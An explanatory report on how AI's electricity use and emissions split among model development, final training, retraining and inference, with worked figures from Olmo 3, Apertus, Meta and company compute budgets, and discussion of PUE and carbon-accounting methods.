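# How much of AI's growing environmental impact comes from training, retraining and inference, and how the sources are separated

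## The total to be divided and the stages of a model's life

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers, most of them in data centres, which are large buildings that house servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Generating electricity for the servers releases greenhouse gases wherever power stations burn coal or gas, and making the servers causes further emissions. International agencies estimate how much electricity the world's data centres use each year, and some technology companies report their own consumption, but these figures are almost always totals that don't separate the electricity used to build new models from the electricity used to answer people's questions.

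Estimates of how the total divides vary widely. Some of the disagreement comes from missing data, but a good deal of it arises because researchers draw the line between "training" and "use" in different places, so the definitions have to come before the numbers.

### From first experiments to everyday use

In computing terms, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Inference means running the model to produce an output, such as a reply to a user's question.

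Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI, puts the training of a recent leading language model at around 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot reply at around 10¹⁴. On those figures, one training run takes as many calculations as a trillion replies. Energy use is not exactly proportional to the number of calculations, since chips handle some jobs more efficiently than others, but the figures illustrate the problem of comparing one huge job with a vast number of tiny ones.

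"Training" and "inference" are too coarse for energy accounts. Before a company can build an assistant that helps people fill in their tax returns, for example, its engineers have to find out what works. They train dozens of small models to compare settings, abandon some runs that go wrong, and have an older model write thousands of practice questions about allowances and deadlines. All of this is development, the computing done before or alongside a model's final training run.

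Final training covers the runs that produce the model the company releases. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. For the tax assistant, engineers might fine-tune the model on examples of good advice and then apply reinforcement learning. In this step, the model attempts many answers, a scoring program rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

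In January the assistant opens to the public, and someone asks it whether the cost of a bicycle for commuting is deductible. Generating the reply is deployment inference, which is inference that serves users or products. The model also performed inference during reinforcement learning, when it produced attempts for scoring, and the older model performed inference when it wrote practice questions. The chips did much the same work each time. But no customer received those earlier outputs, so the energy used for the attempts counts as final training, and the energy used for the practice questions counts as development.

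Then the government changes the allowances, and the assistant's answers go out of date, so the company trains the model on the new rules. Such further training of a model already in use, whether to keep it current or improve it, is called retraining.

Published accounts do not all use these four components. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026), a report from the Belgian university KU Leuven, distinguishes data collection, experimentation, training and deployment, with no separate category for retraining. Company accounts usually combine development and final training as research and development compute (computing power). A reader who compares "training" figures from two sources may therefore be comparing a single run with years of research.

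### Energy, overhead and carbon

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and energy is power multiplied by time. A one-kilowatt (kW) heater uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) in an hour. A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh), a million make a gigawatt-hour (GWh) and a billion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for the energy use of countries and industries. One large data centre can draw 100 megawatts, which Rottenberg and colleagues equate with the demand of 100,000 households. If it drew that much all year, it would use 876 GWh, or about 0.88 TWh.

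Some of this electricity goes to cooling, power conversion and lighting rather than to computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means 0.2 kWh of overhead for every kilowatt-hour that reaches that equipment.

PUE does not account for how power is divided inside the servers. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the AI chips. Cooling takes a significant share of the rest, and ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans also need power. Suppose the PUE is 1.2 and the AI chips take 45 of every 100 units of energy entering the building. Multiplying chip energy by PUE gives 54 units, little more than half the true figure. Many estimates of training energy start by multiplying hours of chip use by the chip's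 power and the PUE. They come out too low unless the power figure includes each chip's share of the rest of the server.

Multiplying energy use by carbon intensity gives emissions. Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, with methane and other gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. It can be close to zero on a grid that runs on hydropower or nuclear plants and high on one that runs on coal.

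Companies can choose between two ways of counting the emissions from their electricity. The location-based method uses the emissions of the grid where the computing took place. The market-based method credits a company with clean power it has paid for, through contracts with wind and solar farms or certificates for their output, even if its servers drew on a grid with many gas plants. Critics cited by Rottenberg and colleagues argue that market-based reports can greatly understate what data centres emit. The choice affects how emissions are counted for a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, calculates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that data-centre companies' renewable power contracts are equivalent to almost half of the sector's current consumption.

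These quantities combine into the basic formula:

emissions = sum over components of (equipment energy × PUE × carbon intensity)

The components are development, final training, retraining and deployment inference, and each can have its own equipment energy use, PUE and grid emissions per kilowatt-hour. For example, a training run might occupy 1,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip and its share of the server drawing 1 kW. The equipment would use 1,000 × 1 kW × 720 hours = 720,000 kWh. At a PUE of 1.2, the building would use 864,000 kWh. The run would cause about 346 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, or 43 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.05 kg.

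The formula gives operational impact, which comes from running hardware. Embodied impact comes from making and disposing of the hardware, including mining metals, manufacturing chips and shipping servers. It must be added separately and is harder to divide, because a single chip may be used for all four components over its life. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2021 review that attributed 30% of the emissions of all information and communication technology to embodied impact and 70% to use. That figure includes phones and laptops, which sit idle much of the time. The embodied share is probably smaller for an AI server that runs day and night, and smaller still where the electricity comes from high-carbon sources.

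### How large the total is

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. That is around 1.5% of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the IEA's latest projection of roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030. Data centres mostly run services other than AI, such as email, video streaming and banking. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA data to assign about 155 TWh of the 2025 total to AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh to all others.

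The 155 TWh is the best available starting point for a division among the four components, but it measures the electricity used by AI-focused data centres, which is not the same as the electricity used by AI. The IEA defines these centres as those with large numbers of servers carrying accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. They can also do other work, and some AI work runs on ordinary servers elsewhere. AI work is also getting harder to separate from other computing as AI features spread into search engines, office software and other products.

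The larger figure also depends on what one counts. The 485 TWh includes servers, cooling and lighting, but excludes cryptocurrency mining and users' phones and laptops. The Energy Institute, using data from S&P Global, gives 788 TWh for the same year. Our World in Data traces up to two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency, which S&P includes, and suggests that much of the rest arises because S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it. What a measurement includes is called its system boundary. Mixing boundaries can badly distort a share. AI-focused centres account for 32% of the IEA's total, but dividing the same 155 TWh by the S&P figure would give 20%.

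The global numbers for emissions are rougher. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. Dividing that by 485 TWh gives an average carbon intensity of about 0.36 kg per kilowatt-hour.

A total alone does little to show how AI's energy use divides between training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, consumed 0.31 TWh. Our World in Data notes that this is only 0.2% of the 155 TWh, and cites the comparison in support of the view that inference dominates AI's energy use. The comparison is weak evidence for that view, though inference may well dominate. The 0.31 TWh covers only one model, and excludes the experiments behind it and everything other developers trained that year.

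### Why a meter cannot separate the stages

A building's meter records how much electricity is used, but not what it is used for. This matters less when each component has its own machines, as was once roughly the case at some companies. *Aryl* (2022), a paper on a job scheduler of that name, describes an operation that trained models mainly on one type of Nvidia chip and served users mainly on another, in separate clusters. A meter on each cluster would have given a reasonable split between training and inference. But user traffic peaked for about four hours at night and fell before dawn, so inference chips sat idle while training jobs waited in a queue. The scheduler lends those idle machines to training and takes them back when traffic rises, so the inference cluster's meter also records electricity used for training.

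According to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's description of its own service, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, every server node answers users during the daytime peak. At night, when demand falls, the company moves some nodes to research and training. A data center run this way could draw nearly constant power for 24 hours while the split between inference and other work changed.

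Companies also shift capacity for longer periods. After OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company had to "take a bunch of compute from research" to keep up with demand, co-founder Greg Brockman recalled in remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. The hardware did not change and total electricity use presumably changed little, but some of the energy moved from development or training to deployment inference.

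Counting chips instead of reading meters doesn't separate training from use either. The IEA models electricity demand from server shipments, and its accelerator category covers chips for both. Separating them would require the operator's records of which job ran on which machine and for how long, matched to power measurements. Operators can keep such records but seldom publish them.

### Shares of energy, emissions and growth

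An exact split of the energy is not enough to split the emissions, because training and inference can run on different grids. Suppose that for every 100 kWh a company uses, 40 go to training in a region with clean power and 60 go to inference in regions that use more fossil fuel. Inference would then cause more than 60% of the emissions. These figures already include data-center overhead such as cooling, measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE).

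| | Energy | Carbon intensity | Emissions | Share of energy | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 kWh | 0.1 kg/kWh | 4 kg | 40% | 14% |
| Inference | 60 kWh | 0.4 kg/kWh | 24 kg | 60% | 86% |

Inference uses 60% of the energy and produces 86% of the emissions. Under market-based accounting, the company could buy enough clean power to cover its inference and count those 60 kWh as zero-emission. Training would then account for all the reported emissions, even though no machine had changed.

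Differences of this size occur in practice. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures for two older language models, DeepMind's Gopher and the openly released BLOOM. Training Gopher took 1,066 MWh on a grid emitting 330 grams per kilowatt-hour, and training BLOOM took 433 MWh on a grid emitting 57 grams. With PUE included, the emissions were about 380 tonnes for Gopher and 30 tonnes for BLOOM. Training Gopher used two and a half times as much energy as training BLOOM and produced nearly thirteen times the emissions.

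A company can train a model far from its users, near a hydroelectric dam for instance, because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. But training is not always cleaner than inference. xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, where, as Ostrovsky recounts, it had hastily put up gas turbines.

A component's share of the total also differs from its share of the growth. AI-focused centres used about a third of data-centre electricity in 2025 but accounted for nearly three-quarters of that year's increase, because their consumption rose by 50% while the whole sector's rose by 17%. The same can happen among the components. Suppose development, final training and retraining together use 50 units in one year and 60 in the next, while deployment inference goes from 30 to 60. Inference then uses half of the second year's total but contributes 30 of the 40 units of growth, or 75%. Finding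 out what is driving the increase therefore requires figures for two dates, with the same boundaries between components.

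## Development and final training: where building a model begins and ends

A developer's published "training" figure nearly always covers the final run alone. The experiments around that run can use several times as much electricity.

A run is final training if its result becomes part of the released model, even if it is only two hours of fine-tuning. Otherwise it is development, even if it takes a month on thousands of chips. Development can also continue after the final model is trained. Kyutai, a Paris laboratory, spent nine months building Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, found that 11% of the project's computing went to safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers change or remove one ingredient of a model to see what it contributed. Kyutai did most of this work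 after training the final model, so defining development as "everything before the final run" would leave most of it out.

The starting point is harder to identify. Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier projects to draw on, so its records go back to the first experiments. An established laboratory reuses code, data and lessons from its previous models, and nobody can say what fraction of last year's failed experiments belongs to this year's release. This makes it hard to calculate the full environmental impact of one model. It matters much less for dividing up a year's electricity use, because each experiment counts as development in the year it ran, whichever model it helped.

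### What published training figures leave out

One of the earliest estimates included development. In 2019, as López-Rauhut and colleagues recount, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum compared the impact of training a language-processing model once with the impact of tuning it and of the whole research project behind it. Google and Meta later published carbon figures for the training of models such as T5, Gemma, OPT and the Llama family, but left out research and development. OPT's developers released a logbook of the problems they ran into but gave no figure for the computing involved. DeepMind's report on Gopher excluded "compute arising from development, pre-emption, or other sources of inefficiency", so the comparison of Gopher with BLOOM above covers only final runs.

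BLOOM's final training run took 31% of the project's computing on the cluster where it ran. If energy use was proportional to computing, the project used about 1,400 MWh on that cluster, including 433 MWh for the final run. This estimate omits any computing the project did on other machines.

Final-run figures also differ in method and scope. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, point out that the Llama developers assumed their chips drew full power throughout, while Gemma's developers gave one emissions total for pretraining several models. Company-wide accounts include more than final runs. Researchers at Facebook, for example, combined research, development and training in a single "offline training" category, so readers cannot isolate the final runs.

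### The Olmo 3 measurements

The most complete energy measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used to build Olmo 3, a family of language models in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning.

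The two versions share a base model. The team pretrained it on about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), continued training on a smaller body of selected text (mid-training), and then trained it to handle long documents. Post-training began with fine-tuning on examples, followed by preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

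The team trained on Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, and logged their power at intervals of less than a second. It multiplied the readings by 1.74 to add the rest of the servers and the network, and by a PUE of 1.2 to add the building's overhead. Pretraining the larger model, for example, took 1.05 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour) at an average of about 650 watts:

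681 MWh at the chips × 1.74 × 1.2 = 1,423 MWh

The cluster is in Texas, where the local supplier's electricity emits 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour, so this one run caused about 472 tonnes of emissions.

The chip readings are measured, but the factor of 1.74 is an estimate from Epoch AI. Its analysts multiplied 1.53, which covers the other parts of a server, by 1.14, which covers switches and management computers. They took both numbers from Nvidia's specifications for a newer system, the GB200, at peak load. An error in the factor would change Olmo 3's total but hardly affect the split, because the same factor applies to every run on the cluster. The exception is a job in which GPUs spend most of their time waiting. Fans and memory keep drawing power then, so multiplying a low GPU reading by 1.74 probably underestimates the job's power use.

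| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1,947 MWh | 647 t |
| Development runs | 6.85 million | about 8,300 MWh | 2,757 t |
| Data generation | 4.87 million | about 2,030 MWh | 675 t |
| Making the hardware | n/a | n/a | 172 t |
| Total | 13.2 million | about 12,300 MWh | 4,251 t |

The energy figures for development and data generation are the emissions divided by 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour. The data generation row is the least certain. The team did that work on Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, and estimated the power of its AMD chips at 200 watts per logical GPU. Reproducing the published 675 tonnes requires applying the Texas cluster's overheads and carbon intensity to Frontier.

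Excluding data generation, development runs took 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of GPU energy. With data generation included, the final runs account for 16% of the 12.3 GWh, so a report covering only those runs would omit most of the electricity.

### How much the development share has grown

Morrison and colleagues contrast their 82% with "about 50%" in the team's 2025 study of earlier OLMo models. The 82% is development's share of total GPU-hours, whereas the 50% is development energy as a percentage of final-training energy (459 MWh against 913 MWh). In the 2025 study, development used a third of the combined energy and 41% of the GPU-hours (680,000 of 1.65 million). Development's share of GPU-hours therefore rose from 41% to 82%, a steeper increase than in the published comparison.

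Total emissions, however, grew less than the reported totals suggest. Those rose more than eightfold, from 493 to 4,251 tonnes, but the earlier study counted only GPU power and PUE, without the newer factor of 1.74. Applying that factor to the older models' electricity raises their total to about 840 tonnes and reduces the increase to roughly fivefold.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the doubling of development's share to the number of training stages. Each stage has its own settings, data and design choices, which the team has to test before committing to them. A laboratory that only pretrains goes through one major cycle of experiments, while they count at least six for Olmo 3. The later stages also have short final runs, so the trials soon use more GPU-hours than the final runs do. The final preference-optimisation runs took fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, and the preceding experiments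 took 65,000.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |

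The explanation is right about each stage but accounts for less of the overall rise than one might expect. Post-training added many trials, but they were small, so removing all the post-training stages from the table lowers the development share by only three points, to 79%. Pretraining and mid-training experiments make up most of the total, and the 2025 study already included trials of mid-training recipes. The larger change seems to be that the team experimented far more on the base model, especially on the choice of training data.

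### A check from company accounts

The Allen Institute is small compared with the companies that use most of the industry's chips. Those companies don't publish job records, but a few figures on their computing budgets are public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the budgets of three companies with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

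| Company | Period | Research and development compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The cost of their final runs is an estimate, which starts from the number of calculations each run needed:

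cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. For example, at 25% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second completes 8.9 × 10¹⁷ in an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ calculations would need about 1.12 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $2.2 million. Denain and Wu allow utilisation to vary from 15% to 35% for pretraining and the price from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Utilisation is less certain still for reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

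They matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, to allow for the delay between computing and launch. One product can change the result substantially. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and excluding the Hailuo family lowers the company's final-run share from 22.6% to 12.2%. The 12.2% figure is too low because the total budget still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is too high because its disclosed spending covers computing bought from other firms but omits any research on its own servers.

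OpenAI's figure is based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which include projections for the rest of that year. The documents list $1 billion for research, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending on top of $3 billion for training. The final runs' share would be 8% if the company spread the cost over three years, and 12% if it did not spread it at all. The estimate for GPT-4.5, the largest model in the group, assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. Depending on those numbers and the chip price, the estimated cost of that run ranges from $130 million to $1.2 billion.

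With errors of that size, we can't determine from the accounts whether the share spent on final runs at OpenAI is 8% or 20%. But the accounts do make it hard to believe that final runs took most of the money at any of the three companies, and the Olmo 3 measurements independently support this conclusion.

Shares of spending can differ from shares of energy, though, because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At $2 per GPU-hour and with Olmo 3's overheads, a dollar of pretraining at 650 watts corresponds to about 0.68 kWh. During reinforcement learning, a dollar corresponds to only about 0.18 kWh for the chips that update Olmo 3's parameters, which draw 130 to 220 watts because they spend about three-quarters of the time waiting for answers. Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less fully than final runs do because of debugging, failed jobs and gaps between runs.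 If OpenAI's development chips drew half as much power on average as those on its final runs, development would account for 90% of the spending but about 82% of the energy. In Olmo 3's logs, the two shares differed by only about one percentage point, but job logs don't include chips that a company has rented and left unused.

Multiplying every published final-run figure by five or six would not give reliable totals for building the models, because the projects differ too much. Final training took less than 4% of Moshi's computing, against 59% of GPU-hours in the 2025 OLMo study. Novelty explains part of the range. Moshi's text component, a fairly standard language model, had a final share of 15.5%, while the new speech components needed far more trial and error. Differences in records also contribute, since López-Rauhut and colleagues had logs of early exploratory work that other studies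 lack.

The omission greatly affects comparisons with inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 computing about equally between inference and research and development. If final runs still made up a tenth of research and development, "training" in the narrow sense would be only about 5% of the company's computing.

### Cases that test the definition

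During reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time answering questions. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, one group of GPUs generated attempts averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and another used the scored attempts to update the parameters. Generating attempts used 87% of the energy in the post-training stages that the model doesn't share with Instruct. For the smaller Think model, the figure works out to 72%. Long attempts are the main reason that post-training the larger Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training its Instruct counterpart.

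A monitoring system that recognised inference by its pattern of computing would classify this generation as inference, like chatbot traffic. This report counts it as final training when it happens in the runs behind a released model, and as development when it happens in trials. The choice matters less for Olmo 3 than one might expect from the 87%. Generation in all the final runs used about 100 MWh, or 5% of final-training energy, because pretraining is so much larger. Including trials, generation took 11% of the project's GPU-hours.

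Olmo 3's developers used existing models to write synthetic training data and to filter out questions that were too easy. This is development, although one could argue that it belongs with final training because the data shapes the released model. Counting it that way would raise final training's share of Olmo 3's electricity from 16% to 32%. The work could also be classed as inference, since it involves running models. Together with generation for reinforcement learning, it used roughly 3,200 MWh at the team's estimate of 600 watts per chip, about a quarter of the electricity used to build Olmo 3.

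The proportion can be much higher. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes small language models trained entirely on synthetic text. Generating text took 10,804 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, and training took 4,936. The 600-million-parameter model's own training run took 843 GPU-hours, slightly fewer than a comparison model trained on Wikipedia text. Four models share the final dataset, and adding a quarter of the GPU-hours used to produce it brings this model's total to 2,379, about two and a half times the comparison model's.

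Those totals also leave out about 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the first examples. PleIAs made the calls as part of development, but for Google they were a customer using its product. A worldwide split should count their energy once, as development. Google cannot reliably know what its customers do with the answers, so company figures for deployment inference are bound to include some development by other laboratories.

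**A base model with several releases.** Building the shared base of the larger Olmo 3 models took 1,515 MWh. Post-training added 98 MWh for Think and 6 MWh for Instruct, bringing the total to 1,619 MWh. If each model's documentation gave the full energy use of its final training, including the base, adding the two figures would give 3,133 MWh, nearly double the energy actually used. A total should count the base once, as Denain and Wu do in their estimates. Dividing the base's energy between the models is a question of allocation. When a company continues training a base that is already in public use, the new work is retraining.

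If a company finishes a full-size run and then decides not to release the model, the run counts as development, even though it looked the same as final training when it ended. The 2025 OLMo study's list of final runs includes six unreleased models, which were trained for internal experiments and used 84 MWh in total. Moving them to development raises development's share of energy from 33% to 40%. The increase would be larger for a company with one very large abandoned run. Because the label depends on a business decision, two companies that did identical computing could report different splits. When a job is run twice, both runs can count as final training. Olmo 3's team fine-tuned its larger model at two different settings and merged the results, so both runs are part of what it released.

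Outright failures are easier to classify and usually use less computing. In the Moshi project, 1,472 of the 3,534 logged runs (42%) failed, but they used only 10% of the computing because Kyutai stopped most of them early.

Laboratories can use AI agents to propose experiments, write the code and read the results. Morrison and colleagues expect such automation to increase development's share further, but they offer no measurement. The experiments an agent launches are development, but the agent's own inference is harder to classify because it may run on the same servers that answer customers. Suppose a company uses 40 GWh for experiments, 10 GWh for final training and 50 GWh on servers running finished models, and its own research agents account for 10 GWh of that 50. Building models takes 50% of the total if energy is sorted by machine and 60% if it is sorted by purpose. The definition here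 follows purpose, so the agents' inference counts as development. As agents take on more of a laboratory's research, a company that sorts by machine will report the growth in their energy use as growth in inference.

### What a developer has to record

To measure this component, a developer needs a log of each computing job's purpose, GPU-hours, measured power, site and date. Cluster software already records most of this. PleIAs took its totals from such records, but its categories describe the kind of computing, such as "training", which mixes trial runs with the runs behind released models. Separating them requires a second tag for purpose, which someone must revise when the company decides what to release.

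Tagging need not take much work. In the Moshi project, 13% of the logged runs used 89% of the compute, and 19 runs used 30%. A laboratory could classify its few hundred largest jobs by hand and estimate the rest without losing much accuracy.

Power readings are often missing. Kyutai had none, so López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that GPUs ran at 95% of their maximum in every job, which makes each activity's share of operational energy equal to its share of computing. That may be close enough for a whole project, but it can be badly wrong for a single stage such as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, where chips spent time waiting.

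The log should record where each job ran because carbon intensity varies widely between sites. The Allen Institute trained one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on LUMI, a hydropowered supercomputer in Finland, and counted its 149 MWh as emission-free. A twin of that model, trained elsewhere, used 114 MWh and caused 70 tonnes of emissions. The log should also record dates, so that each job is counted in the right reporting year. With dates, Denain and Wu would not have had to guess how many months passed between a company's spending on a model and the model's release.

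## Retraining: the recurring cost of keeping a model current

A model's parameters reflect the data that existed when its developers trained it. As the world changes, the model's answers get worse, sometimes quickly. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated this with small models that distinguish malicious from harmless network traffic. After the traffic changed, a model that was not retrained was right 29% of the time, compared with 84% for one retrained on a fixed schedule. Engineers call this kind of change in the data "drift" and usually respond by retraining the model.

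### Forms of retraining

A developer can retrain a model from scratch, keeping its design but using newer data. This takes about as much energy as the original training run, or more if the developer adds the new data to the old. Starting from the existing parameters and training only on recent data usually uses less energy. Many companies do one or the other on a schedule, every night or every month, whether or not the model has become less accurate.

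Online training updates a model's parameters continuously as new data arrives, while the model is serving users, rather than in separate runs. Recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts people see, are often trained this way.

Customers retrain models too. A law firm might fine-tune a general language model on its own contracts. It could use the provider's servers or, if the developer has released the parameters, its own servers. One job may need little energy, but 10,000 jobs at 50 kWh each would use 500 MWh.

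In continued pretraining, the developer resumes pretraining on a large body of new data, often to add abilities as well as knowledge. The resulting model usually gets a new version number.

How often a model needs retraining depends on how fast its data goes out of date. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta retrained its search models every hour and its translation models every week. The paper also cites an estimate that language data can lose half its predictive value in just under seven years, which suggests that a general language model can go much longer between updates than a search or recommendation model.

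### When a retrained model counts as a new one

Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public institutions, shows how much can depend on what counts as retraining. Version 1.0, released in September 2025 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, was pretrained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, the team continued pretraining from the existing parameters, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The new models can interpret images and sound and can handle texts four times as long.

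The logged continued-pretraining runs took about 2 million GPU-hours. At an assumed 560 watts per chip module, they used 1.1 GWh, against roughly 5 GWh for the original pretraining. Whether the 1.1 GWh is retraining depends on what makes a model new:

| Rule | Final training | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A model is new if its training started from scratch | 5 GWh | 1.1 GWh |
| A model is new if it has a new version number | 6.1 GWh | 0 |

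The choice of rule doesn't change the total, but in an account covering only the months of the upgrade, it would move all 1.1 GWh from one component to the other. Version numbers are a poor guide because companies choose them for marketing as much as for technical reasons. A developer could avoid reporting any retraining by giving every monthly update a new name.

Apertus 1.5 counts as retraining as defined here, despite its new abilities, because the team started from models already in use. A run from scratch also counts as retraining if it repeats an existing model's recipe on newer data to replace that model, but it counts as final training if the design is new. Some cases will be borderline, such as a replacement with the same design but twice the parameters, and a company should state how it counted them.

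By the same rule, the law firm's fine-tuning counts as retraining, although the firm may think of it as the final training of its first AI product. Otherwise, a worldwide account would count thousands of models as new when their training took only an afternoon.

At 1.1 GWh, the Apertus upgrade appears to have used about a fifth as much energy as the original. But that figure excludes some phases of training, as well as post-training, evaluation, ablation studies and the time when reserved chips sat idle. The whole project had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, which Xu and colleagues convert to about 5 GWh. The logged runs account for only 22% of that. The remaining 3.9 GWh included both retraining and development, but the published total does not separate them.

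The 5 GWh for Apertus 1.0 covers only pretraining, not the experiments that came before it, so it can't be used to show that upgrading the model took as much energy as building it. That would require comparing the total energy use of the two projects, and no such comparison is available.

### Number of retrainings times energy of each

For a model with separate retraining runs, the calculation is short:

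annual retraining energy = number of retrainings × energy of each

Suppose a company retrains a model every week and each run uses 10 MWh. Retraining then uses 520 MWh a year. If the model also makes a billion predictions a year at 0.2 Wh each, those use 200 MWh, so retraining accounts for 520 of the 720 MWh needed to operate the model.

| Predictions a year | Inference | Retraining | Retraining's share |
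|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 200 MWh | 520 MWh | 72% |
| 2.6 billion | 520 MWh | 520 MWh | 50% |
| 10 billion | 2,000 MWh | 520 MWh | 21% |

How often a model is retrained affects retraining's share of operating energy as much as traffic does. With 10 billion predictions a year, moving from weekly to nightly retraining would raise retraining energy to 3,650 MWh and its share from 21% to 65%. More efficient inference also raises the share. If the company halved the energy per prediction, weekly retraining would go from 21% to 34% of operating energy, though it would use the same amount of energy as before.

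Boavizta's *How to model a machine-learning workflow*, a guide to estimating the footprint of digital services, also notes that training can easily account for most of the footprint when a company retrains an internal model weekly for a few users. The guide treats the footprint of a company that only sends questions to someone else's chatbot as essentially all inference.

The formula assumes that every run uses the same energy. This is reasonable if the developer drops the oldest week of data whenever it adds a new one. If the developer keeps all the data, each run uses more energy than the last. If the first run uses a year of data and 10 MWh, and energy rises in proportion to the data, the 52 runs would use 775 MWh rather than 520.

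The energy used for the original training run is spread over more predictions the longer people use the model, so the amount per prediction keeps falling. But retraining uses more energy each time. In the example, weekly retraining adds 0.52 Wh to each prediction at a billion predictions a year, and that amount stays the same every year unless traffic or the schedule changes.

### Meta's production models

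The most detailed company figures, now old, come from Wu and colleagues. They measured the energy used by six models in production at Meta: one language model for translation and five that ranked or recommended content. Together these models accounted for the vast majority of Meta's inference computing. The team converted the energy to emissions with location-based carbon intensities and a PUE of 1.1, then sorted the emissions into three categories. Offline training covered experiments and training on historical data, online training covered continuous updates from recent data, and inference covered serving users.

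For the recommendation models, training and inference caused about equal emissions. For the language model, inference caused 65% of emissions and training 35%. The figures cover online training and inference for the period that offline training lasted, so a longer window would have reduced the offline share.

These results show that training can remain a large part of a model's footprint even when the model serves billions of people. They do not isolate retraining. Online training is retraining, but a weekly refresh on stored data would be counted as offline training, along with the experiments. The paper also plots the three categories as bars without giving their values, and its text states only the combined share for training.

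Data handling complicates the split further. Wu and colleagues divide the energy used for one recommendation model, RM1, into 31% for data storage and processing, 29% for experiments and training, and 40% for inference. Without the data share, training takes 42% of the remaining energy. But most of the data that Meta's systems read was for training, and assigning all the data energy to training would raise its share to 60%. A model that learns continuously needs a steady supply of fresh data, and counting only the energy used by the training chips would miss the energy used to supply that data.

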